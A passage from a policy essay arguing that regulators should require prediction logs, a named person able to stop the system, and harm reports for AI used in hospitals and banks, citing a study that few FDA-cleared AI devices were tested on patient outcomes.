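The main argument for binding rules is that voluntary monitoring is weakest where a good record makes it seem unnecessary. A bank or hospital pays for monitoring itself, while borrowers and patients suffer most of the harm from a missed error. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned competitive pressure and a lack of incentives to report incidents. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) provides some evidence of what happens without a requirement. Of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025, Lunde could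 link only 34 to registered prospective trials, and only three to an evaluation of outcomes such as death or readmission. Three is very few, even though the search may have missed some trials and a tool that only measures structures on a scan may not need one.

Much of this disagreement is about how to measure performance, where flexibility makes sense because the methods are still immature. But nobody can investigate an alarm, or correct for a model's influence on outcomes, without a log of its predictions, the thresholds in force and what staff did next. Regulators could require that log now, along with a named person who can stop the system and a report on people who lost treatment or credit because of it. The records would be a modest expense for a large hospital or bank, and investigators could still use them if the monitoring methods of 2026 turned out to be wrong.
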